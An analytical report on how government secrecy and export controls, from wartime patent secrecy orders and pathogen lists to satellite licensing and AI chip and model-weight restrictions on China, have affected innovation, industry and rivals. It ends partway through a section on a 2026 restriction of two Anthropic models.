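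In wartime any one of the four reviewing agencies could put an invention under secrecy, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted an order. This took two to six months, and reviewers tended to "play it safe". The orders covered more than weapons. At the height of the war, over half the applications in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber became secret.

Simply comparing secret patents with others would be misleading, because reviewers had chosen the important inventions for secrecy. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents of the same class and year. Gross avoided this problem by using the end of the war. On 30 November 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. By then, an invention from 1941 could have been secret for four years, but one from the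 spring of 1945 for only a few months.

Gross could therefore test whether patents kept secret for longer did worse than others of the same class and year. They did among companies and inventors without government research contracts, whose secret patents filed in 1945 were almost 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. About 13,000 patents that reviewers had considered and left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy made the difference. Gross found no detectable effect on inventions by government contractors, who could get permission to share their work with military suppliers.

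The gap came mostly from patents filed three or four years after the original. Later inventors cited the long-secret patents about as often as the others, so what was lost was a few years of improvements rather than the ideas themselves. The patent office did not print citations until 1947, so the record is incomplete for the earliest inventions, but Gross found a similar pattern in how new technical words spread through patent titles.

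Secrecy also delayed sales. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that reviewers had never considered appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. Customers may have suffered less than the inventors, because a substitute may have been available in the meantime.

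The larger the share of a company's wartime patent applications in a field that were made secret, the less likely the company was to patent in that field again. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small companies and those without government contracts. These companies may have stopped inventing in the field or kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross leans toward the first explanation because large companies, which would find it easier to rely on trade secrets, reacted less.

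In 1945, when officials discussed whether to continue the programme in peacetime, they already feared that it would lead inventors to hide their work. Industry groups gave similar warnings in 2012, after the patent office asked for comments on using secrecy orders to protect the country's economic security as well as its defence.

### Whether the secrets stayed secret

To see whether the orders worked, Gross followed 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents, including nearly 100 from secret patents. Until 1945, the words from secret patents were no more common than the rest, in the text of other patents or in the millions of books Google has scanned. Then their use jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade. Since the secret inventions were more important on average, people would probably have written about them sooner if they could.

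This is good evidence that the inventions stayed unpublished. It doesn't show whether foreign governments obtained them, because a spy who copied a radar design would not have published it. Wartime censorship and military classification also kept technical information from being published, so the patent office's secrecy orders don't account for the whole effect. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Its patents remained secret after the war, but Soviet agents inside the project had already passed on some of its most valuable information.

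### Secrecy orders in peacetime

De Rassenfosse and his co-authors examined what harm secrecy does in peacetime. They identified 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had been under a secrecy order for a time. Other inventors could not cite these patents while they were secret, so the researchers looked instead at the older public patents on which each secret invention had built. If secrecy kept a useful idea from other inventors, fewer people should have gone on to develop that line of work.

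They matched these older patents with others of the same class and year that had received the same number of citations up to that point, but had led to an invention the government did not make secret. After the secrecy order, the patents that had led to a secret invention received about 1.35 fewer citations than the others, a shortfall of 41% relative to the average of 3.31 for both groups together. Five years after the patent office published the secret patent, the shortfall was 45%, so inventors had not caught up.

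Another statistical method, better suited to small counts, gave a fall of 29%, so the "40%" loss is probably best read as between a quarter and a half. The direction of the result is more certain than its size. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found no effect from orders that lasted less than a year. They expected this because the patent office then published patents only when it granted them, which took about two years. Since late 2000, the office has published most applications after 18 months, so an order can now cut off information sooner.

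Citations fell more among other companies than among defence contractors, which would be the most likely to have secret inventions of their own. This suggests that the missing inventions were not simply secret too. The study covers only orders that the government eventually lifted. Inventions that are still secret may be the most sensitive, and nobody without access to them can tell how much work they would have inspired.

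### Nuclear weapons, codes and universities

Secrecy orders don't apply until an official acts, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it, unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Even a physicist who worked out a bomb design alone from library books would have no right to publish it.

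The government tested this rule in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court decided whether the rule could lawfully stop a journalist from publishing an article based on public sources and interviews.

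Officials had less success restricting research on cryptography. In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned an engineers' society that researchers might break export laws by presenting cryptography papers at an international conference. The speakers took legal advice and went ahead. In 1978 the patent office put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler for citizens' band radio designed by a group of private inventors. Davida's university protested, newspapers publicized both cases, and the government lifted both orders within months.

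The agency then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing. Some did, but the agency could only ask for changes. By then the main ideas of public-key cryptography had been in print for several years. The government had more influence later, when it used export licences to limit what software companies built into their products.

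University scientists in other fields were having similar arguments. In 1982 the Pentagon's objections led authors to withdraw more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego. President Reagan settled the general question in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If the government pays for such research, it can keep it secret only by classifying it.

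The directive makes officials decide early and explicitly whether to restrict research, so a university can know before it accepts a grant whether its students will be able to publish. It protects less than universities sometimes assume, because it doesn't cover a company's proprietary research and makes an exception for restrictions that Congress has imposed by law, such as those it placed on biologists in 2001 and 2002.

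### The list of dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a commercial supplier by pretending to run a laboratory. No law stopped a private citizen from owning them. Congress responded by requiring a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving any of them.

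Before 2001, American laboratories did not have to register dangerous biological material they already had. When someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists that year, killing five people, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with the bacterium and got one that was probably incomplete. New laws then required laboratories to register what they possessed and required background checks on staff. They also barred certain people from access, including most citizens of countries that the government accused of sponsoring terrorism. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered.

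These rules restrict who can handle a pathogen. They don't stop scientists from publishing what they learn. In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University measured the effect on research into anthrax and Ebola. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. Morse gives their figures for the number of papers published per million dollars of American research funding:

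| Subject | Before the 2002 law | After | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (listed) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola (listed) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

There was also a smaller increase for the unlisted bacterium. Dividing by it leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, and Morse warns against blaming the rules alone. After the anthrax attacks, the government greatly increased funding for research on biological weapons. New laboratories take years to build, and money for developing a vaccine may produce few papers. *Klebsiella* researchers did not get a similar increase, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of expanding a field quickly.

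More people published on both pathogens after 2002, and newcomers kept entering the field, although authors also left at a higher rate than in the comparison group. The researchers did not find the collapse that some scientists had feared. According to a summary from CMU Portugal (2010), a partnership between Carnegie Mellon and Portuguese universities, there was no mass exodus, and no small group of institutions came to control access. The US Army's laboratories became much more collaborative.

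American scientists worked with foreign colleagues on more Ebola papers, but on fewer anthrax papers that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Much of that anthrax work needed no dangerous material, so listing the bacterium may have discouraged collaboration that the rules barely restricted. The extra funding again makes the result hard to interpret, since it could have led Americans to choose new partners at home.

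### How much secrecy a listing could add in AI

A secrecy order can only suppress what people would otherwise have disclosed, and leading AI companies disclose much less than they used to. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and described its training data in 2020, but when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 it withheld both, along with the amount of computing used, citing competition as well as safety. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from new questions and newly added companies, but developers were especially unwilling to discuss training data and computing.

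It would therefore be wrong to apply the 40% loss from peacetime secrecy orders to these companies. Suppose a company makes 100 useful discoveries in a year and would publish ten, while a group of universities makes 100 and would publish 90. A complete ban on publication would suppress ten of the company's discoveries and 90 of the universities', even though the universities' work probably worries officials less.

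A secrecy order might not reach a developer that keeps its training methods as trade secrets, since the process starts with a patent application. To cover such methods, Congress would need something closer to the born-secret rule, and it would have to define dangerous AI knowledge clearly enough for a programmer to recognise it. That is harder than defining a bomb design, because the same methods may be used to train both dangerous and harmless models.

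A rule of that kind could add secrecy even where companies publish nothing, because commercial secrets leak. Researchers change employers, and in California, where many of them work, companies generally can't stop them from joining a competitor. They aren't allowed to take documents with them, but they remember which experiments failed. Under a legal duty of secrecy, a researcher could go to prison for telling a new employer about those experiments. The government could also keep a method secret long after the company would have been willing to publish it.

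Whether secrecy would slow a foreign rival depends on what the rival already knows. Wartime reviewers could lift an order when they learned that the enemy had comparable technology. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published detailed accounts of how they train their models, which an American order could not withdraw. Secrecy would be more useful for a method that only one or two American companies had found, provided they could also keep out spies.

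The burden would also fall unevenly among companies. Gross suggests that compulsory secrecy may benefit established firms, and those that already rely on secrecy, because it keeps information from their competitors. A leading AI company might lose little from a listing, while a start-up that needed to show investors its method could lose its best chance of raising money.

Officials could instead copy the approach of the pathogen list, restricting access to the weights of certain models while leaving researchers free to publish. A university group studying such a model might then need secure computers and background checks, and might have to exclude foreign colleagues, as Anthropic had to when the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June 2026. The anthrax figures suggest that research would continue but each paper would cost more. A rich company could afford this more easily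 than a university.

Research that makes models safer would be among the work most exposed to these rules. Companies that hide their training methods still publish studies of how models behave and how to detect deception, and outside researchers need close access to a model to check those studies. Biologists have faced the same problem. Morse notes that Casadevall and Relman argued that the pathogen rules could hinder research on vaccines and treatments, and so leave the public more vulnerable to the listed diseases.

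## Satellites and AI chips: effects on sellers and on the countries cut off

The burden of the rules on dangerous pathogens falls mostly on American laboratories. Strict export licensing can also burden American companies, as well as the foreign customers they can no longer supply. Both effects are clearest in commercial satellites, which the United States licensed as weapons from 1999 to 2014, and in advanced AI chips, which have needed a licence for export to China since 2022.

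### How satellites became munitions

From 1976, the State Department licensed commercial satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The government moved them to the Commerce Department's dual-use list in 1996, but Congress ordered them back in 1998. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) traces the reversal to the failure of two Chinese rockets.

American companies had been launching satellites from China, and from 1990 each launch required a US presidential waiver. In the mid-1990s two of the Chinese rockets failed. An insurance broker would not cover further launches until the Chinese launch company explained what had gone wrong, and the company asked experts, including some from the American firms Hughes and Loral, to help. It did not invite US officials. A rocket that puts satellites into orbit has much in common with a long-range missile, so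 critics in Washington feared that the experts had helped China improve its missiles. The US government fined Hughes and Loral heavily.

Reclassifying satellites was an indirect way to deal with this danger. The violations mainly concerned information about the rockets, which the companies' satellite licences had not covered even under the looser rules. The new law also applied to a television satellite for an operator in Luxembourg. The best argument for the law was that companies would have to ask permission more often. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company with an export licence for a satellite needed no further licence to let foreign engineers work on it or to discuss it with them.

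### The fall in American satellite sales

The transfer took effect in March 1999. Some companies had to register, in effect, as arms dealers, according to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*. Boeing and Lockheed Martin already knew the rules because they sold fighter jets and missiles, but a small company that made only satellite parts would have had to learn them.

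The American share of the world market then fell, though estimates differ because they use different measures. Satellite Today (2000), in a piece that blamed export controls, looked at contracts for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. The Space Review gave averages for the whole commercial market, and Hoffner used manufacturing revenue.

| Source | What it measures | US share before the change | US share afterwards |
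|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite Today | Geostationary contracts | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) |
| Freethink | Orders for communications satellites | About 80% (late 1990s) | About 50% (2000) |
| The Space Review | Average commercial market share | 83% | 50% |
| Hoffner | Manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005), then 69% (2013) |

The first three rows suggest a sudden and serious loss, but a handful of contracts could explain much of the drop in the first, because companies order few large satellites in seven months. Only the last row includes a recovery, which came while satellites were still on the munitions list.

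Revenue figures also lag orders by years, because the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, typically at least three years after the customer bought it. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department was in charge of licensing. American companies had previously dominated the market under munitions licensing.

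Government surveys asked companies about sales lost to export controls. In a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies blamed ITAR licensing for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, equal to about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of its total revenue. A Commerce Department study published in 2014 put the losses at $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. About a quarter of respondents said they had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR. Only 23 companies, or 1.9%, had moved production or research abroad.

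The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that the United States lost $21 billion of satellite manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009, according to Breaking Defense. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual loss in the 2007 survey. Companies may have missed some losses in the survey because they had no record of foreign operators that never asked for a quote. The association had an interest in a high estimate. Neither figure measures compliance costs, such as the salaries of staff who prepared licence applications.

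### Satellites without American parts

European companies used freedom from the American rules as a selling point. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts on the American munitions list. A customer could launch one from China without US approval. The Space Review reported that Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to US export rules since the change and had chosen European ones instead.

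Advocates of reform often cited these satellites, which were less independent of American parts than their name suggested. The State Department found that American suppliers had sold parts for the most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, without the required licences. By 2013 its maker, Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the whole line. Evidently, even a European company with a commercial reason to replace American parts found it hard to do so.

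Hoffner attributes more of the fall in market share to the telecoms slump. The dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled plans for a large constellation. A slump reduces all manufacturers' sales, so it lowers the American share only if American manufacturers' customers cut back more than other buyers. That is plausible, because all three operators were American. But the slump had barely begun in early 2000, so it can't easily explain the drop in contracts then.

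The controls probably caused an initial shock, which the slump made worse, and large manufacturers then learned to work within the controls. The recovery to 69% makes a permanent collapse unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the lasting harm was small, because total revenue can rise through sales to the American government while foreign customers stay away. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* still said that the 1998 law had helped foreign rivals gain market share.

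### What changed in 2014

Pentagon budget cuts gave officials a reason to help manufacturers find other customers. According to Hoffner, automatic spending cuts in 2013 reduced the Pentagon's space budget by 62%, while commercial satellite revenue was at a record high. In May 2014 the government published rules that moved most commercial, scientific and civil satellites back to the Commerce Department, as SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014) reported. The rules took effect that November.

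The reform kept the embargo on China, so no American part, however minor, could go there, even inside a foreign satellite. It made sales to Europe and Japan easier but did not reopen the Chinese market, for which companies had designed the ITAR-free satellites. Its effect on market share is hard to isolate because revenue from new orders would not appear until about 2018, when companies were planning constellations of thousands of small satellites.

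Nobody has measured whether the controls slowed China's space programme. China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellite in 2000. Satellites usually take at least three years to build, so work on it must have begun before the 1999 transfer. BeiDou therefore wasn't a response to the transfer, and it shows that China already wanted its own systems. Chinese operators couldn't buy American satellites under the controls but could buy European ones, so there is little reason to think the controls caused a long delay.

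### What restricted customers cost American suppliers

The evidence on sellers is better for more recent controls. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined what happens to American companies when the Commerce Department restricts sales to one of their Chinese customers. The department does this by adding the customer to a list, most importantly the Entity List, which includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. An American supplier then needs a licence to sell controlled items to that customer, and officials usually refuse.

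The researchers found 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes on the lists and used a commercial database to identify their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to listed customers. Both groups faced the trade war, so tariffs are unlikely to explain the difference.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
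|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by about a quarter of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| New Chinese customers | Down 60% to 68% |
| American customers | No significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million, for a total of about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in that part of the study. Banks also reduced term loans to the affected companies, charged them higher interest and gave them less time to repay.

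Suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Crosignani and colleagues found no increase in the number of customers these suppliers had in the United States or allied countries over the next three years. Suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list. They may have worried that these customers would pass goods to a listed company, or that the government would list them next. Satellite companies had similarly avoided some exports they could have applied for permission to make.

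*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding the affected shares responded by selling shares in companies that export to China. A control on one customer can therefore make companies that never sold to that customer less attractive to investors.

We can't infer from these results what the October 2022 chip rules cost Nvidia. The study covers share price events in every industry from 2010 to 2022, and the restrictions it examines applied to named customers rather than to a type of chip. AI chip makers also had unusually strong demand from other customers, and a company that can sell everything it makes to American data centres loses much less when it loses China. American cloud companies account for about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022, according to a blog post, *How much US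 compute is China renting from the cloud?* (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022.)

### How much computing power China has

The first question about the chip controls is whether they have left Chinese developers with less computing power. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI also found that this share had fallen over time and was smaller than that of any one of the top American cloud companies.

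The fall isn't entirely due to the controls, since American companies were also spending at a rate few buyers could match. But Epoch AI included Huawei's chips in the 5%, so China's domestic output had not made up the difference. Manufacturing limits may partly explain this. A Chinese article from May 2025 reported that SMIC was mass-producing chips with an older 14-nanometre process and had only begun trial production at 7 nanometres, with lower yields and less capacity than the Taiwanese company TSMC.

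Smuggling has made up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Trade records offer some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

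Smuggling on this scale shows that chips are getting past the controls, but also that the controls have some effect. Chinese companies would have little reason to use smugglers if they could buy enough chips legally, and they probably pay extra, as Soviet buyers did.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on how Chinese companies use their chips. A separate estimate based on supply is nearly the same, though the ChinaTalk author acknowledges that both could be wrong and agree only because their errors happen to cancel out.

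Rented chips are the largest unknown. A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. Cloud companies don't publish how many chips they rent to Chinese companies, but the blog post that counted American cloud companies' chips estimated that the total could be from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure would add about as much computing power as smuggling does, and the high figure would be more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China has.

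### Sales reopened and rentals restricted

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department reopened sales to China of the H200, an improved version of the H100, by agreeing to consider licence applications case by case. But it kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and reaffirmed it in a memo in May, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model that July. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused the company of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also said Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company ran short of computing power within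 days of the release and stopped taking new subscriptions.

In early November Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, called this a loophole, because American law did not then restrict cloud companies' sales of computing power to Chinese customers. The remote access rule of 19 November was meant to close it.

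The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to data centres they know will supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the second requirement if they report the shipments. The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

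"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A data centre could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese start-up without a licence, but not 800. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, which makes it harder to get around than the old limits on single computers. A company could still rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres. Those chips would be fine for answering customers' questions but awkward for training one large model, because chips have to keep exchanging results during training.

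The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. These systems run on the same kinds of chips as other AI, so a data centre needs some way to check that a customer isn't using the chips to train a chatbot. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. BIS will decide each application individually, so the rule's effect depends largely on how many it approves.

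The first effects came quickly. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power.

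This is a forecast from unnamed sources, and it depends on a complete cut-off. Moonshot might exaggerate the damage to encourage officials in Beijing to help, or play it down to reassure investors. A longer interval also wouldn't necessarily mean a longer lag behind American companies, since each new model could improve more on the last.

A second Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model of about 3 trillion parameters in November but was already behind schedule. One of the sources blamed part of the delay on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, and said the chip rule could push the launch into 2027. The effect of the chip controls is hard to separate from that of the limits on distillation, because both came at the same time and distillation had been a way to compensate for the chip controls. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*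 (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found increasingly sophisticated methods of using American models' answers to make up for restricted chips.

### How controls encourage substitution

In late November Z.AI released a different model, built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets the model match models three or four times its size. The company might have developed that design anyway, but a chip shortage is a good reason to look for one. Critics of export controls argue that such shortages speed up the development of Chinese alternatives.

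Suppose a Chinese data centre can buy a foreign chip for $20,000 or a domestic chip with half the performance for $15,000. It buys the foreign one. If an export control makes that impossible, the data centre needs two domestic chips, costing $30,000, to do the same work. The control slows the data centre down by making its computing 50% more expensive, but it also gives a Chinese chipmaker $30,000 in sales and a customer who can report faults. If the chipmaker eventually matches the foreign chip's performance and price, the data centre no longer has a reason to switch back.

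An American restriction also shows officials, who may have dozens of industries asking for subsidies, where dependence on imports is dangerous. It also settles arguments within companies about whether to buy domestic parts. A purchasing manager who chose an untested domestic part in 2015 was taking a risk, but after a cut-off the imported part may look riskier.

Crosignani and colleagues found signs of this substitution. Restricted Chinese companies lost American suppliers but gained enough Chinese ones that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue also rose at foreign suppliers not subject to American controls, especially those in countries allied with the United States. The Dutch company ASML, for example, kept selling chipmaking machines to China for years before its government restricted them. But supplier counts don't measure quality, so a company could look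 unaffected even if it had a worse supplier for every part.

CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* cites a study that found controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology companies to produce more high-quality innovations. The United States had not yet restricted AI chips across the whole of China, so Chinese companies had more alternatives than they did under the later restrictions.

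DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models surprised American competitors in early 2025, relied on the H800, one of the chips Nvidia had designed to avoid the 2022 limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's efficient V3 and R1 models as an adaptation to the controls, but their success is better evidence of what good engineers could do with a slightly restricted chip than of what they could do without one.

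Both readings can be right over different periods. The evidence that the controls have left Chinese developers short of chips is fairly strong: their share of the world's supply is small and falling, chips are smuggled on a large scale, and products have been delayed or suspended. The evidence that Chinese chipmakers will replace the lost supply is weaker so far, but it would take longer to appear. Washington's frequent reversals may ease the shortage without removing the incentive to develop substitutes. Reopening H200 sales gives Chinese developers better chips now, but customers who expect another restriction still have reason to invest in domestic ones.

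### The 35 chokepoints

In 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American technology. That year the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* published a series on 35 technologies that China had to import because it could not make good enough versions itself. They included chipmaking machines, aircraft engines and special steels. Chinese policy documents had often contained complaints about foreign control of key technologies, but CSET notes that they rarely listed which ones.

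The series blamed Chinese companies for much of the problem. According to CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints*, these companies preferred trusted foreign suppliers to domestic ones with untested or inferior products. A foreign restriction takes that choice away, which Chinese officials had found difficult to do themselves.

By May 2025 China had made breakthroughs or partial progress in 60% to 70% of the 35 technologies, according to a Chinese article translated by Zhang (2025) in *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies*. In the introduction, Zhang makes the stronger claim that China had broken foreign monopolies in that share of them. The article, however, counts chipmaking machines as a partial breakthrough because a Shanghai company had delivered a 28-nanometre model, although its light source and other core parts still came from abroad.

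| Progress by 2025, according to the article | Examples |
|---|---|
| Full or nearly full replacement | Large gas turbines, steel for aircraft landing gear, laser sensors for self-driving cars |
| Partial | Chip production, chip design software, operating systems, aircraft engines |
| Still dependent | Extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines, electron microscopes, tools for polishing chips |

The article gives no method or definition of a breakthrough, and it praises the strategy it assesses. Even if the count is right, it doesn't show what American controls achieved. Many of the 35 were ordinary imports, and a growing industrial economy would have learned to make some of them anyway. A fairer test would compare them with similar products that China imported in 2018 but the newspaper left out.

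China's progress varies across the list, and it remains most dependent in areas such as advanced chipmaking equipment, where foreign controls are strict. That could mean that the controls work, or that governments restricted the machines that were already hardest to copy. Progress is now mixed on aircraft engines, Ding and Dafoe's example of a lasting lead. The article says China's newest military engine performs as well as the one in the American F-22, while its engine for airliners had not yet been certified as safe to fly.

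Chinese inventors have also become less dependent on American research. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matched phrases in Chinese patents with phrases in scientific articles, in the fields that American law treats as key technologies. By 2025 the phrases were more likely to appear in Chinese articles than in American ones in most of these fields, including AI and semiconductors. The exceptions were biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing, where the gaps were small and shrinking. China was also publishing much more research over these years, which could have produced the same pattern without export controls. And a country can know the science without being able to make the product, as with the chipmaking machines.

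A list of dependencies can also lead a government to spend money on the wrong things. The Asymmetric, a newsletter, gives the example of ballpoint pens. In 2011 China's science ministry began a project to end imports of the tiny steel balls in pen tips. Five years and 60 million yuan later, a state-owned steelmaker announced success, and its shares rose nearly 30%. But the new steel did not work well with pen makers' Swiss machines or their Japanese and German ink, and the market was too small to justify a production line. China reportedly still imported 80% of its ballpoints years later.

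## Frontier AI models under export control, 2025 and 2026

BIS had controlled advanced AI chips for a little over two years when it tried to control the models trained on them. On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the Commerce Control List. The Trump administration abandoned that rule, then restricted two models by letter in June 2026. China proposed its own list four months later.

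### The AI Diffusion Rule

The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak. A developer that ran 25,000 of these chips at 40% of their peak speed would reach the threshold in about four months:

25,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

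Open-weight models were exempt, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. So were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their developers had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train them. BIS had in effect built foreign availability into the definition, since there was little point in guarding a model weaker than one anyone could download. The boundary would move whenever somebody released a better open-weight model, without any amendment to the rule.

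The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also let companies send weights to many places without a licence. Suppose an American developer had a closed model above the threshold:

| What the developer wanted to do | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Store the weights in Malaysia, in an American or Japanese company's data centre that met the security rules | No |
| Store them in a Malaysian company's data centre | Yes |
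| Store them in China | Yes |
| Let customers in Malaysia use the model online | No |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | No |

Because of the exemption for published weights, a developer would need permission to give its weights to one Malaysian company but not to publish them for everyone. This seems odd, but BIS could expect few developers to use the exemption as a way around the rule, because a company that sells access to a closed model has a strong commercial reason not to publish it.

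The security rules required data centres to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, in server rooms without windows. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. The strictest conditions applied to any connection fast enough to leak the whole model within six months. For 2 trillion bytes of weights, that threshold would be about 127,000 bytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

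The rule also applied to some models that Americans had no part in training. If a French company trained a model in Norway that was above the threshold, the model's weights could still fall under American export rules because the company had used controlled American chips.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The announcement did not repeal the rule, and a year later GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

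The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 and confirmed that it had never enforced it. The entry for model weights had been in the regulations for 22 months, including the entire dispute with Anthropic. Officials could have started enforcing it in June 2026, but that would not have stopped foreigners from using a model online.

### The letter to Anthropic

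Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had safeguards to block dangerous requests and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems.

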